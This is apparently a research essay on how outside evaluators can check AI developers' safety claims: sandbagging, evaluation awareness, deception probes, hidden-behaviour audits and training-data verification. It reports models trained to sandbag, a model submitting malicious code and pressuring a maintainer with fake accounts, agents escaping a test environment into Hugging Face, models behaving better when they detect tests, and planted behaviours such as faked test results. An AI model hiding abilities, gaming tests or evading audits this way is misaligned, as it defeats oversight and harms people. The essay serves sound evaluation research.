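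Baobab's gain need not count as a false alarm for Claim A, because the claim concerns what the model can do, and it matters little whether a low score came from sandbagging or poor elicitation. Taylor and colleagues similarly recommend that developers use training to remove possible sandbagging instead of relying on tests to detect it. But training can also inflate a score. A single demonstration raised most models to nearly 100% at tic-tac-toe, because the opponent always played the same way and the model could repeat the winning moves. An outsider should score the trained copy on problems it can't solve by repeating the demonstration.

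These results suggest that an outsider should ask for a fine-tuning API that accepts the relevant examples, since the method that helped most needs nothing more. The blue team did badly in phase one even though it held the weights. A version of the model without refusals would not have been enough, because training the models not to refuse did not raise any of their scores. For Claim A, at least one demonstration should come from hazardous biology, because a model that hid only its biology knowledge might show no change after training on mathematics. An evaluator who wrote the multiple-choice questions already has the answers needed for that demonstration.

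Taylor and colleagues are careful about how far these results extend:

- The red team trained the sandbagging into the models directly. A real model might have to reason about when to sandbag, and could reveal this in its chain of thought.
- Models with passwords may be easier to restore than ones that sandbag for their own reasons. A model might perform well in training to avoid being changed, then sandbag again afterwards.
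- Most of the tasks had clear correct answers. For open-ended research, nobody may be able to write a perfect demonstration.
- Both sandbaggers in the final game came from the same Llama model, and ten models across the two games, with one blue team, are too few to estimate detection rates.

### Why anyone would hide an ability

One could reasonably object that current models have little reason to sandbag. Training usually rewards high scores, and a model would need some goal beyond the test to hide an ability. Taylor and colleagues think that today's models, without special training, would probably not sandbag in a way that reliably escapes detection. On this view, outsiders would do better to use their limited time to write harder questions.

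The developer could itself hide a model's hazardous ability. It has a commercial interest in a low hazard score and usually knows when evaluators are testing the model. Taylor and colleagues deliberately trained models to underperform, and say this setup represents a malicious developer trying to fool evaluators. A small red team managed this with open models. A developer could also hide an ability by accident, through shallow unlearning that hides knowledge without removing it. Che and colleagues recorded low scores before tampering with the models, which shows how convincing the result could look to someone who could only prompt them.

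According to *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 the System Card*, a commentary from June 2026, Anthropic announced that in a narrow set of cases it would alter queries and steer Fable 5 to give less help with developing frontier AI, without telling the users affected. The aim was to keep others from using the model to build competing ones. After strong criticism, Anthropic dropped the plan within 48 hours, and the product now shows users when it switches them to a weaker model. Under the original plan, an outsider who tested those abilities through the public service would have measured a deliberately weakened system.

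Fine-tuning through a developer's API is weaker evidence if the developer is dishonest, because the developer could train a different model from the one in the safety case. An outsider could check that the fine-tuning service works by teaching the model an invented, harmless fact. This test would not show which model had learned the fact, so the outsider would still need an enclave or a neutral operator to confirm the weights.

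A developer could also train a model to resist fine-tuning. The unlearning method that held the WMDP-Bio score to 0.36 was an attempt at this. It severely reduced the model's fluency, though later methods may do better.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, threatens the last condition of Claim A. It can make a model look safer than it is, or less safe than it is if the model treats nothing in the test as real.

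This contributed to an incident at UK AISI in July 2026, in which the institute gave Mythos 5 a hacking challenge with internet access and without its usual filters. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the most serious case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. During the attack, Mythos 5 had described the people it was targeting as simulated. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) says that no real-world harm resulted.

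The institute published its technical inquiry, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), in October. The researchers built 100 simulated hacking challenges and counted how often models tried to deliver malicious code to a target outside the exercise. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs. Among Anthropic's later models, Opus 5 did so in 1% of runs, Mythos 5.1 in 0.3% and Opus 5.5 in none.

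This looks like a large improvement, but the later models also suspected much more often that their conduct was being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell how much of the decline came from better behaviour and how much from recognising the test. They rightly warn evaluators not to dismiss bad behaviour just because the model said its surroundings were simulated, since Mythos 5 had said this about real people.

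These results concern behaviour, so they don't show that any model hid a biology capability. But an exam in hazardous biology is probably easier to recognise as a test than a realistic hacking task is. If models can change their behaviour when they recognise a test, a developer needs some evidence that the models' scores don't change too.

### Measuring awareness from outside

One way to measure evaluation awareness is to show a model a transcript and ask whether it came from a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) did this with 12 models and 746 transcripts, using only API access. It reports the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing would give 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. In each family of closed models tested, the newest scored highest.

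The method's results depend on how the questions are worded, and a fixed set of questions can underestimate a model's ability by as much as 0.08. About 11% of the variation in scores comes from which model wrote the real conversations. A more basic limitation is that the method tests whether a model can recognise a test when asked, and the model may not do this while answering a biology question.

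Reading the chain of thought avoids prompting the model to consider whether it is being tested, but it misses awareness that the model does not write down. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple et al., 2026) cites UK AISI's results for two Anthropic models. Between Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, the share of tests that the model identified as tests when asked afterwards rose from 12.5% to 45.5%. The share in which it mentioned being tested without prompting fell from 11.0% to 2.3%, so someone who read only the reasoning would have concluded that awareness was falling.

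The October inquiry found a similar gap. In 2% of runs, Mythos 5 raised the possibility that its conduct was being tested, but when asked about the purpose afterwards, it identified a test of its conduct in 45% of runs. The question may have prompted some of those answers.

A model's answer also may not reveal what guided its actions. Mythos 5 often continued an attack in situations where it said, when asked separately, that continuing would harm a real person. Järviniemi and colleagues say it is unclear how to verify the model's reasoning or its answers, because both come from the model under investigation. They still call the chain of thought crucial to understanding the incident.

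The evaluators had access to unsummarised reasoning. For Mythos 5 and Opus 5, they counted the models' actions in runs with summarised reasoning, but analysed the reasoning in separate runs with the full text. An outsider who receives only summaries can see what a model did but may miss a brief suspicion that it was being tested.

A model's activations might reveal evaluation awareness that its text doesn't. Anthropic says in its system card for Mythos 5 that evaluation awareness and reasoning about being graded are significant and "not always verbalized". The company has since used internal measurements to score transcripts from its automated behavioural audits. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), cheema reports that 43% of transcripts from Mythos 5.2 showed test awareness connected to a specific choice, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos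 5.1. But cheema objects that the system card gives little indication of whether this awareness makes the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Outsiders without access to the activations also can't check the 43% figure.

Even that access might not be enough. Donnelly and colleagues made a model organism, a model with a known property for testing research methods. They trained a 27-billion-parameter model to add the symbol § to its answer whenever it treated a prompt as a test, and not to mention testing in its reasoning. When told it belonged to a model family that uses the symbol, the model added § to 99.7% of its answers on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, but its reasoning mentioned a test question in only 17% of a sample. On real user chats, it added the symbol 14.8% of the time.

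The researchers then tried to predict from the activations whether the symbol would appear, using ten probes and two other kinds of internal analysis, all built on the original model. None consistently did better than chance. The researchers describe this as an easy setting in several respects, because the model relied on conspicuous signs of a test. A developer's own tools may work better, but an outsider has no good reason to assume so. For now, outsiders can use unsummarised reasoning to make a minimum estimate of awareness, but they cannot dependably find the rest from activations.

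Outsiders can measure changes in behaviour more directly. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task with a tempting way to cheat, then added one line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. With that line, Fable 5.2's cheating fell from 34% of runs to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and peralice calls the findings very tentative, but it required only prompts and measured the effect that cheema could not find in Anthropic's report. An outsider could add a similar line to the biology exam, although finding no difference would mean little if the questions already looked like a test.

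Evaluators can also make tests harder for models to recognise. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly et al., 2026) describes scenarios that none of the tested models could reliably distinguish from real use. Outsiders can use Li and colleagues' method to check this for a new test through an API. A set of 400 multiple-choice questions about pathogens is much harder to disguise as ordinary work, so for Claim A, fine-tuning the model on a correct demonstration and testing it again would probably be more useful. If the score stays low, evaluation awareness becomes a less likely explanation, unless the model can also resist the training.

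## Claims based on looking inside the model

Claim B of the invented safety case, that probes find no deception, could mean three different things. The weakest reading is only that a probe can distinguish the developer's examples of deception from the developer's examples of honesty. A stronger reading is that the developer has found the internal pattern that causes deceptive behaviour. The strongest is that the model has no hidden tendency to deceive.

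| Claim | What would confirm it | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Separation: a probe tells two sets of examples apart | The same scores on the developer's examples, and similar scores on fresh examples of the same kind | Activations, or just the probe's scores, from the weights named in the safety case |
| Cause: a direction in the activations produces the behaviour | Adding or removing it changes the behaviour as predicted, and a random direction of equal size does not | Permission to change activations and rerun the model |
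| Absence: the model has no hidden tendency of this kind | No known test. Auditors can only show that their methods would probably have found one | Activations, fine-tuning and training records all help, but none is enough |

### How an accurate probe can mislead

A simple probe computes a score from the n activations at one layer:

s = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ

Here h₁ to hₙ are the activations and w₁ to wₙ are the probe's own weights, which the developer fits to examples labelled "deceptive" or "honest". The probe flags any text that scores above a chosen threshold. To rerun it, an outsider needs the probe's weights, the threshold, and the layer and text positions where it reads activations. The outsider also has to supply new labelled examples. If the developer runs the probe on them, the outsider should ask for the scores, because knowing only whether an example was flagged doesn't show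 how close it came to the threshold.

Suppose only two activations matter. The first, r, is 1 when the model is playing a role, and the second, d, is 1 when the model is deceiving someone. Each is 0 otherwise. All of the developer's deceptive examples happen to be role plays, and none of its honest examples are. Training on these examples produces the probe s = 0.8r + 0.2d, with a threshold of 0.5.

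| Conversation | r | d | Score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's example: a liar in a role play | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | Deceptive, right |
| Developer's example: an honest ordinary answer | 0 | 0 | 0.0 | Honest, right |
| New: a false financial report, no role play | 0 | 1 | 0.2 | Honest, wrong |
| New: an honest character in a role play | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | Deceptive, wrong |

The probe classifies all of the developer's examples correctly but misclassifies both new kinds. The developer's data could not have exposed the problem, because a much better probe, s = 0.2r + 0.8d, gives the same verdicts on those examples. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 would catch the false report but still flag the honest character.

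Researchers have encountered less extreme versions of this. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) trained probes on role-play deception in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and tested them on insider trading and sandbagging. Its starting point is that probes that appear to work well on the kind of data they were trained on are sometimes unreliable on other kinds. Similarly, probes in the sandbagging game detected real deception but also reacted to double negatives.

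Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, doubt that a universal deception probe is the right goal. They measure a probe by the chance that it scores a random deceptive example above a random honest one. Their best single probe raised this chance by 0.032, whereas choosing the best probe in hindsight for each type of deception raised it by 0.108. The instructions used to generate the contrasting examples explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, so an outsider also needs them to repeat the work. A developer making Claim B should at least say which kinds of deception its probe covers.

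### Testing for a cause

A probe shows that information is present in the activations, but the model may not use it. Steering tests whether it does. The researcher picks a direction v, often the average difference between the model's activations on two contrasting sets of prompts, and adds it while the model runs:

h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength. An outsider has to supply α, the layer, and either v or the prompts from which the custodian can compute it, and gets back the model's changed answers. Adding any large vector will disturb a model, so a fair test also includes random vectors of the same size and a check that the model can still write sensibly.

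Researchers often use a sparse autoencoder to find directions worth testing. It approximates a layer's activations as a sum of a few "features" from a long learned list, and people or other models label each feature based on the texts that activate it. An outsider needs an autoencoder trained for the layer and model in question, or a custodian willing to train one.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer tool from Anthropic. One copy of the model turns an activation into a short text, and a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from that text. Both copies are trained to make the reconstruction accurate. The texts read like descriptions of what the model is representing, though they often include invented details.

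In one experiment, researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, with a system prompt containing a line of code that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The autoencoder's texts indicated that the model had registered which numbers earned the reward. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in those texts, converted both versions back into activations, and steered the model with the difference. It gave odd numbers more often than when they steered it with a random vector. Because the edit did not mention odd numbers, this is fairly good evidence that what the texts described was causing the even answers. In another experiment, the researchers tried to change the rhyme the model was planning for a couplet, and steering worked only about half the time.

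Findings of this kind can depend on choices that a safety case may not report. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for a hidden motive planted in a smaller model, an autoencoder trained on a layer just before the model's midpoint described it, but one trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through did not. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) examined circuits, the connected parts of a model that researchers identify as performing a task. Findings about them flipped at a rate of 0.73 when the analysis changed in equally defensible ways. Fixing the most influential choice, the metric, lowered that rate by only 0.14. An outsider who reproduces a result with the developer's exact settings therefore learns rather little, and should ask for results under several other reasonable settings.

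### Four ways to check without the weights

The easiest check is to test a behaviour the finding predicts. Anyone with API access to Opus 4.6 could repeat the first half of the odd-number experiment by sending the request with and without the line about rewards. If the answers did not change, that would be evidence against the explanation, although the researchers warn that the model's behaviour on this prompt is brittle. If they did change, the result would fit the explanation, but it would also fit any other that predicts even numbers, and the API cannot show which one describes what happened inside the model.

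Outsiders can also repeat the method on an open-weight model. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) announced the release of training code and finished autoencoders for several open models. Success would show that the method is sound and that other people can make it work, but not that the developer's finding is true of the developer's model. The probe's weights do not transfer between models because each model has its own activations, and a direction that represents deception in one may represent nothing in particular in another.

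How well internal tools work can differ even between models built from the same weights. *How to train your model organism* (2026) planted biases in medical models and had an automated auditor look for them. Internal tools helped with all the models biased by race, but on those biased by age, steering lowered the auditor's recovery of the bias by 0.21. A developer could therefore cite a tool's good results on one model organism, and the tool could still fail on the product.

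In an enclave, an outsider could run the developer's probe on secret examples and know which weights file produced the scores. The GLM-5.1 trial suggests that reading activations this way is practical on a large model, at least for simple probes. Natural language autoencoders would be much harder to use, because training one requires reinforcement learning on two copies of the model, and Anthropic reports that an autoencoder generates hundreds of tokens for every activation it reads. An enclave also doesn't show whether the outsider's labels are right. Labeling deception is difficult because a false answer may be an honest mistake.

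Testing a causal claim requires changing the model's activations, so an outside researcher would normally submit code through a system such as NNsight. The code could add the direction that the developer says controls lying, then random directions, and return only the number of deceptive answers in each case. The developer could still refuse to run the code. The result would also apply only to the prompts tested, so a direction that controls lying in role plays might not control it in financial reports.

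### AuditBench

Auditors may not need to look inside a model if they can find its hidden flaws by reading what it writes. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made the most systematic comparison of the two approaches in *AuditBench*. They fine-tuned Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion parameters, into 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One model subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions. Another fakes solutions to impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results into the code.

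The researchers trained each behaviour into the models using either chat transcripts that demonstrated it or 40,000 invented documents describing tests in which the model had shown it. They then trained the models not to confess, either by having them imitate evasive answers or by using KTO, a method that also penalises confessions. Combining these methods gives four versions of each behaviour.

The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the suspect model and set its system prompt, and in twelve of the thirteen settings it had one other tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and it succeeded if another model judged any of them right. The researchers ran it 16 times on each model with each tool.

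| Setting | What the auditor gets | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Chat alone | Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with helper | The model continues raw text, with no chat format | 58.0% |
| User sampling, with helper | The model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with helper | The auditor writes the start of the model's answer | 51.6% |
| The same three tools, without helper | As above, but the auditor must think of the inputs | 34.5–35.0% |
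| Petri | Results of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | Answers from a model steered towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Four other tools using internals | A second kind of steering, sparse autoencoders, and two ways of translating activations into words | All below 51.6% |

The three best tools use only text, not the model's internals. The helper, a second model that writes many varied inputs and collects the answers, accounted for nearly all the difference in performance. Without the helper, the agent never tried text completion in two-thirds of the runs where it was available. Steering models towards honesty did harm because they often admitted to faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time on these.

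The averages hide large differences between the models. With the helper, text completion succeeded on 86.6% of runs with the document-trained models that had learned to imitate evasive answers, and on 82.6% with those trained by KTO. Since the four groups are equal in size, its average on the transcript-trained models must have been about

(4 × 58.0 − 86.6 − 82.6) / 2 ≈ 31%

so the best tool's lead comes almost entirely from models trained on documents. That makes sense, because a model trained on documents about its own behaviour may simply write another one when given raw text to continue. On the hardest group, trained on transcripts and then with KTO, no tool beat chat alone by more than 2.1 percentage points.

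Tools that used internals helped on the easiest group, averaging 46.9% compared with 40.2% for chat alone. One behaviour in that group was scepticism about AI regulation. Chat alone found it in 1 of 16 runs, and sparse autoencoders raised this to 8 by surfacing features related to AI governance. But text completion and prefilling, both with the helper, each found it in 15. On both KTO groups, the internal tools did slightly worse on average than chat.

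### What text-only auditors still need from the developer

The winning tools don't need activations, but they need more control over the model's input than a chat service usually allows. The service normally adds the markers that separate the user's words from the model's, and a customer who cannot remove those markers cannot have the model continue raw text or write the user's turn. Prefilling requires an API that lets the caller begin the model's answer. Providers can offer or withdraw these features with each new model, so an outsider has to check whether they are available for the exact model in the safety case.

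A developer has some reason to keep these three features from the public, since prefilling can push a model into answers it would otherwise avoid. That is a weaker reason to refuse a vetted auditor, and all three would fit easily into extended API access. AuditBench suggests that an auditor should ask for them specifically before spending much effort negotiating for access to activations.

### The dispute over internal access

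Casper and colleagues' case against relying on black-box audits has grown stronger as models have become better at recognising tests. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) proposes training probes to check whether a model's activations distinguish tests from real use. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) found that text-only methods missed a narrow loyalty planted in a model unless the auditors already knew whom the model was loyal to.

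AuditBench seriously challenges the idea that internal access automatically makes audits better. The tools that used internal access were tested under favourable conditions, with an open model and researchers who had tuned them on a subset of the benchmark, but they still did worse than tools that don't need it. However, the result covers only the particular tools available at the time. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) later tested an improved form of honesty steering on the document-trained models and found the hidden behaviour in 83% to 91% of runs, compared with 35% to 39% for the original steering tool. That is about as good as text completion on the same groups of models, but the paper gives no results for the harder, transcript-trained models.

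Casper and colleagues count fine-tuning as white-box access, but AuditBench's thirteen settings did not include it. Two later methods use it. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned hundreds of copies of Llama to each have a known behaviour, then trained one small add-on that made all of them describe their own behaviour. Attaching the add-on to the AuditBench models raised the agent's success rate to 59%. The paper lists 53% for the next-best tool and 44% for the best tool using internals, but AuditBench reports 58.0% for text completion, so the add-on's lead may be negligible.

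The add-on also depends on a starting model that doesn't already have the hidden behaviour. When the behaviour was in the model before Shenoy and colleagues trained the add-on, the model described it in only 8% to 10% of answers, compared with 22% to 26% when they planted it afterwards. An outsider auditing a developer's flagship model would usually be looking for behaviour that was already there, and would also need the developer to train the copies.

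*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) succeeded on all seven of the AuditBench models it used, from a smaller set built on the 14-billion-parameter Qwen 3. It had screened thirteen and dropped six because they did not show their supposed behaviour clearly enough. Auditors can therefore fail to find a planted flaw because the planting did not work well, though the screening covered only the Qwen models.

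Researchers planted all of these flaws, which is a more serious problem. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow fine-tuning changes a small, readable part of a model's activations, which may make their models easier to audit than one whose bad behaviour emerged gradually in training. That would tend to make internal tools look more effective than they are, while the document-trained models do the same for text completion. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) says it is unclear whether a tool's advantage on planted behaviours carries over to natural ones. The models are also probably much smaller than the frontier systems that safety cases cover.

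The comparison also tests only one additional tool at a time. *How to train your model organism* argues that a real auditor with activations would have the text tools as well, but AuditBench does not show how much activations would add to the best text-based audit. It also measures how well auditors discover flaws, whereas Claim B requires them to check something the developer has already asserted about the model's internals. No amount of text sampling can confirm that a particular direction causes deception.

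Nor does AuditBench say how much a clean audit is worth, because every model in it has a flaw and the agent always makes ten guesses. Suppose an auditor starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden tendency to deceive. Suppose also that the audit finds 58% of such tendencies and never raises a false alarm. After a clean result, the chance is still

(0.10 × 0.42) / (0.10 × 0.42 + 0.90) ≈ 4.5%

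If the audit finds only 22% of flaws, the average across all tools on AuditBench's hardest group, a clean result lowers the chance that the model has such a flaw from 10% to about 8%. Supporting a claim that the model has no such flaw requires a far higher detection rate, measured on flaws like those it might actually have.

Internal access had a clearer benefit in Anthropic's test of natural language autoencoders, but the benefit was small. Researchers trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit known errors in the system that graded it and to hide this motive. Auditing agents without access to the training data identified the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts with the new tool and in less than 3% without it, even when they had sparse autoencoders. In Anthropic's earlier version of this test, in 2025, three of four human teams found the same kind of hidden objective in a model. Fraser-Taliente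 and colleagues note that success in the earlier work depended heavily on access to the training data, which an outsider is no more likely to get than activations.

### Outside checks on proprietary models in 2026

In 2026, no outsider appears to have published a check of a developer's interpretability finding on a proprietary model. Anthropic used natural language autoencoders to audit Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview before releasing them, and reported signs that Opus 4.6 recognised 26% of the problems in a popular coding benchmark as a test. It supported such findings with other methods, including steering and a search of the training data. Supporting findings with several methods is good practice, but Anthropic's own staff did the work, and outsiders can repeat it only on open models.

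Investigators have sometimes had no chance to ask for a model's internals. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and the safety group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts. Henry (2026) points out in *Unread, Not Unreadable* that METR's 91-page report never mentions activations or interpretability. METR could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either. Outsiders can therefore examine a model's internals after an incident only if the developer has kept the model available or recorded its activations at the time.

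The nearest thing to an outside check is OpenAI's arrangement with Goodfire, a company that makes interpretability tools, announced in November. Under the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Goodfire's researchers will analyse the internals of OpenAI's models, mainly to help monitor and debug training. Their primary audience is OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will also publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, which seems fair. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire, whose backers include Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz, Goodfire turned the offer down.

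Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, agreed to assess OpenAI's alignment tests for six weeks without payment. The terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* give it access to the unsummarised chain of thought and at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but do not mention activations. Transluce can ask for more access and will report publicly what OpenAI refused, but it cannot publish any results about the internal-only models.

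## Claims about training data and training methods

Claim C of the invented safety case is that the developer filtered hazardous documents out of the training data and never trained the chain of thought to look innocent. Training ended before any outsider arrived, so outsiders have to rely on the traces it left in the model and on the developer's records.

Developers make four types of claim about training:

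- **Presence:** the developer used a particular text, such as a set of examples of honest behaviour.
- **Absence:** the developer used no text of a certain kind, such as papers on making pathogens more dangerous.
- **Proportion:** the data had a certain mix, such as 2% biology.
- **Procedure:** the developer followed a certain rule, such as never rewarding or penalising the chain of thought.

A claim that the training data contains a particular text is the easiest to verify, because the developer can produce the text and the model may be able to recite it. Auditors with access to the data can check a claim about proportions by taking a random sample, and a small error rarely matters. A claim that something is absent from the data covers every document, so one overlooked folder can make it false. Claims about the training procedure are hard to check because different training histories can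 produce models that behave almost identically, so the finished model is weak evidence of how the developer made it.

Claim C says that certain material was absent from the training data and that training followed a certain procedure. Other parts of the safety case depend on both. If the filter worked, the low biology score in Claim A is more believable, because the model had less material to learn from. The monitor in Claim D depends on the training procedure, because it reads the chain of thought. Real safety cases use similar evidence. Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) discusses training methods and contaminated evaluation data under its claim that the model lacks consistent dangerous goals.

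Some published descriptions of training data are too vague to check. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* lists "safety filtering in-line with Google's commitment to advancing AI safely and responsibly". An outsider can't test that claim because it doesn't specify which documents the filter should have removed.

### Guessing whether a document was in the training data

Membership inference means using a model's outputs to guess whether a given document was in its training data. It works because training on a text makes the model assign that text a slightly higher probability. For a document d with T tokens, x₁ to x_T, the basic score is

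L(d) = (1/T) × [ln p(x₁) + ln p(x₂ | x₁) + … + ln p(x_T | x₁ … x_T₋₁)]

Each p is the probability the model assigned to a token given the tokens before it. A press release full of clichés will score highly even if the model has never processed it. Better tests therefore subtract the score from a reference model that was not trained on the document:

R(d) = L_target(d) − L_reference(d)

The tester flags the document if R is above a threshold, which is usually set so that the test wrongly flags only 1% of unseen documents. To compute R, an outsider needs the model's probabilities for text they supply, so an API that reports probabilities only for the model's own answers is not enough.

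To measure how well such a test works, researchers need documents they know were in the training data and comparable documents they know were not. Many studies have used documents published before and after data collection ended. The two groups differ in topic and wording, so a test can appear to work by detecting only that a text is newer. Das and colleagues showed that simple classifiers that did not use the model could beat the best reported tests on several such benchmarks.

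In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues avoided this problem by controlling the training themselves. They re-ran a 50-billion-token stage in the training of OLMo 2 1B, an open 1-billion-parameter model from the Allen Institute for AI. They paired documents by source, length and difficulty, then inserted one from each pair, chosen at random. The model from the institute's own run was trained on otherwise identical data, so it served as a nearly ideal reference model.

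The table gives results for 4,832 pairs in which the model processed the inserted document once. The third column is the chance that the test ranks a random inserted document above a random held-out one (guessing would score 0.5). The last column is the number of pairs needed for an 80% chance of detecting that the model was trained on a whole collection.

| Reference model | Who could have it | Ranking | Caught at 1% false alarms | Pairs needed |
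|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Anyone with token probabilities | 0.566 at best | 1.6% at most | not given |
| Earlier public version of the same model | Anyone, if the developer published one | 0.603 | not given | 87 |
| Same recipe and data, different random order | Someone who can repeat the training | 0.745 | 3.7% | 14 |
| Identical run without the inserted documents | Nobody outside the experiment | 0.767 | 3.8% | 13 |

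Even with the ideal reference, the test caught less than 4% of the inserted documents. A refined version that allowed for random variation within each document caught 8.8%. Setting a separate threshold for each source caught 52% of the short posts from the question-and-answer network StackExchange, but only 5.5% of the full-length scientific papers, which are closer to what a biology filter would need to remove.

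These rates make a negative result almost worthless for a single document. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 50% chance that a hazardous paper was in the data. If the test catches 3.8% of such papers and wrongly flags 1% of others, then after a negative result the chance is

(0.5 × 0.962) / (0.5 × 0.962 + 0.5 × 0.99) ≈ 49.3%

A positive result may also be weak evidence that a document was in the training data. Banaei and colleagues calculate that if only 0.2% of screened documents were in the training data, more than 99% of flagged documents would be false alarms.

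### Testing a whole collection

Testing many documents together works much better, because the small effects add up while the random variation averages out. If an outsider had 13 suspect papers, 13 matched papers known to be absent from the training data, and the ideal reference, a negative result would lower the probability that the suspect papers were used in training from 50% to about 17%, which would be useful evidence for a claim that they were not.

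For a closed frontier model, however, an outsider would normally lack the reference and not know for certain which papers the model had not seen. In the experiment, scientific papers that the researchers had *not* inserted also became more probable, by 0.0421 on the scale of L, because the model had trained on similar ones. Inserting a paper added only a further 0.0232. Without well-matched comparison papers, an outsider could therefore wrongly accuse a developer of training on dangerous papers when it had removed them all but kept a lot of ordinary virology.

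Repetition makes detection easier. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the test caught 6% of papers the model had processed once, 14% of those it had processed twice, 41% at four times and 79% at eight, although the last two figures come from only about 100 pairs each. Later training weakens the evidence. Documents inserted early in the stage kept at most 21% of their initial effect by the end. The final training that turned the model into an assistant weakened it less, leaving 89% of the average effect.

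OLMo 2 1B is much smaller than frontier models, and larger models generally memorise more, so these rates may not apply to them. The best results on larger models come from fine-tuning data, which is easier to detect. *What Hard Tokens Reveal* (2026) tested a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that researchers had fine-tuned on medical text, and its method scored 0.774 on the ranking measure. On the 8-billion-parameter version, it detected 12.4% of training texts at a 1% false alarm rate. *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (2026) reports an average ranking score of 0.826 and a detection rate of up to 19.8% on one dataset. Both methods used a reference model and would still miss most individual documents.

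A more basic problem is that membership inference tests particular texts, whereas Claim C covers a kind of content. A test on the original paper could easily miss a textbook chapter that explains the same hazardous method in different words. Outsiders also can't test documents they have never heard of.

### Canary strings and tokenizers

A canary string is a long random string that an author puts in a document so that people can check whether a model was trained on that document. BIG-bench, a collection of language-model tests, includes one in its files, along with a request that developers exclude those files from training data.

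Canaries solve the comparison problem because each one is a randomly chosen string, so any other random string of the same form is a fair comparison. An outsider can generate a million such strings and get the model's probability for each. If the model assigns the real canary a higher probability than any of the others, the chance of that happening by luck is about one in a million. The outsider doesn't need probabilities if the model writes out the canary when given its first few characters.

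If a model can reproduce a document's canary string, that is strong evidence that the string was in its training data. Failure to reproduce it is only weak evidence that the document was excluded, because the model may have processed the string too few times to memorise it, or the developer may have deleted the string and kept the rest of the document. Most hazardous papers contain no canary. Publishers of sensitive biology could add them, which would help with testing future models.

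Outsiders can sometimes estimate the proportions of different kinds of text in the training data from the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Developers often publish the tokenizer even when they keep the model closed. The usual method of building one starts with single characters or bytes, merges the adjacent pair that occurs most often in a sample of text into a new token, and repeats this many thousands of times. The order of the merges therefore shows which pairs were most common in the sample.

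To take an invented example, suppose that pair A occurs 30 times per thousand characters in English and 5 times in French, while pair B occurs 10 times in English and 20 times in French. If the tokenizer merged A before B, then A was at least as common in the sample. With a as the share of English,

30a + 5(1 − a) ≥ 10a + 20(1 − a)

so a is at least 15/35, or about 43%. Each merge gives more limits like this one, and thousands of them together can narrow the estimate considerably. In *Data Mixture Inference* (2024), Hayase and colleagues used this method to estimate that 39% of the text behind GPT-4o's tokenizer was not in English.

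Outside researchers can estimate the mix of text in a tokenizer's training data from the order of its merges, without querying the model. But a developer may train the tokenizer on different text from the model, and the method only separates broad categories, such as languages or computer code. A few thousand hazardous papers among billions of documents would hardly affect the merge order.

### Re-running part of the training

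The methods above try to reconstruct training data from its effects on the model. A developer that wants to be believed can instead disclose the data and help someone check that the model was trained on it. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) call this a proof of training data and describe tests for it.

1. The developer commits in advance to a random number that fixes the model's starting weights and the order of the data.
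2. During training, it regularly saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of the weights at that moment.
3. It gives a verifier the training data, the code and settings, and all the checkpoints.
4. The verifier runs cheap tests on every segment between two checkpoints and repeats the actual training for a few of them.

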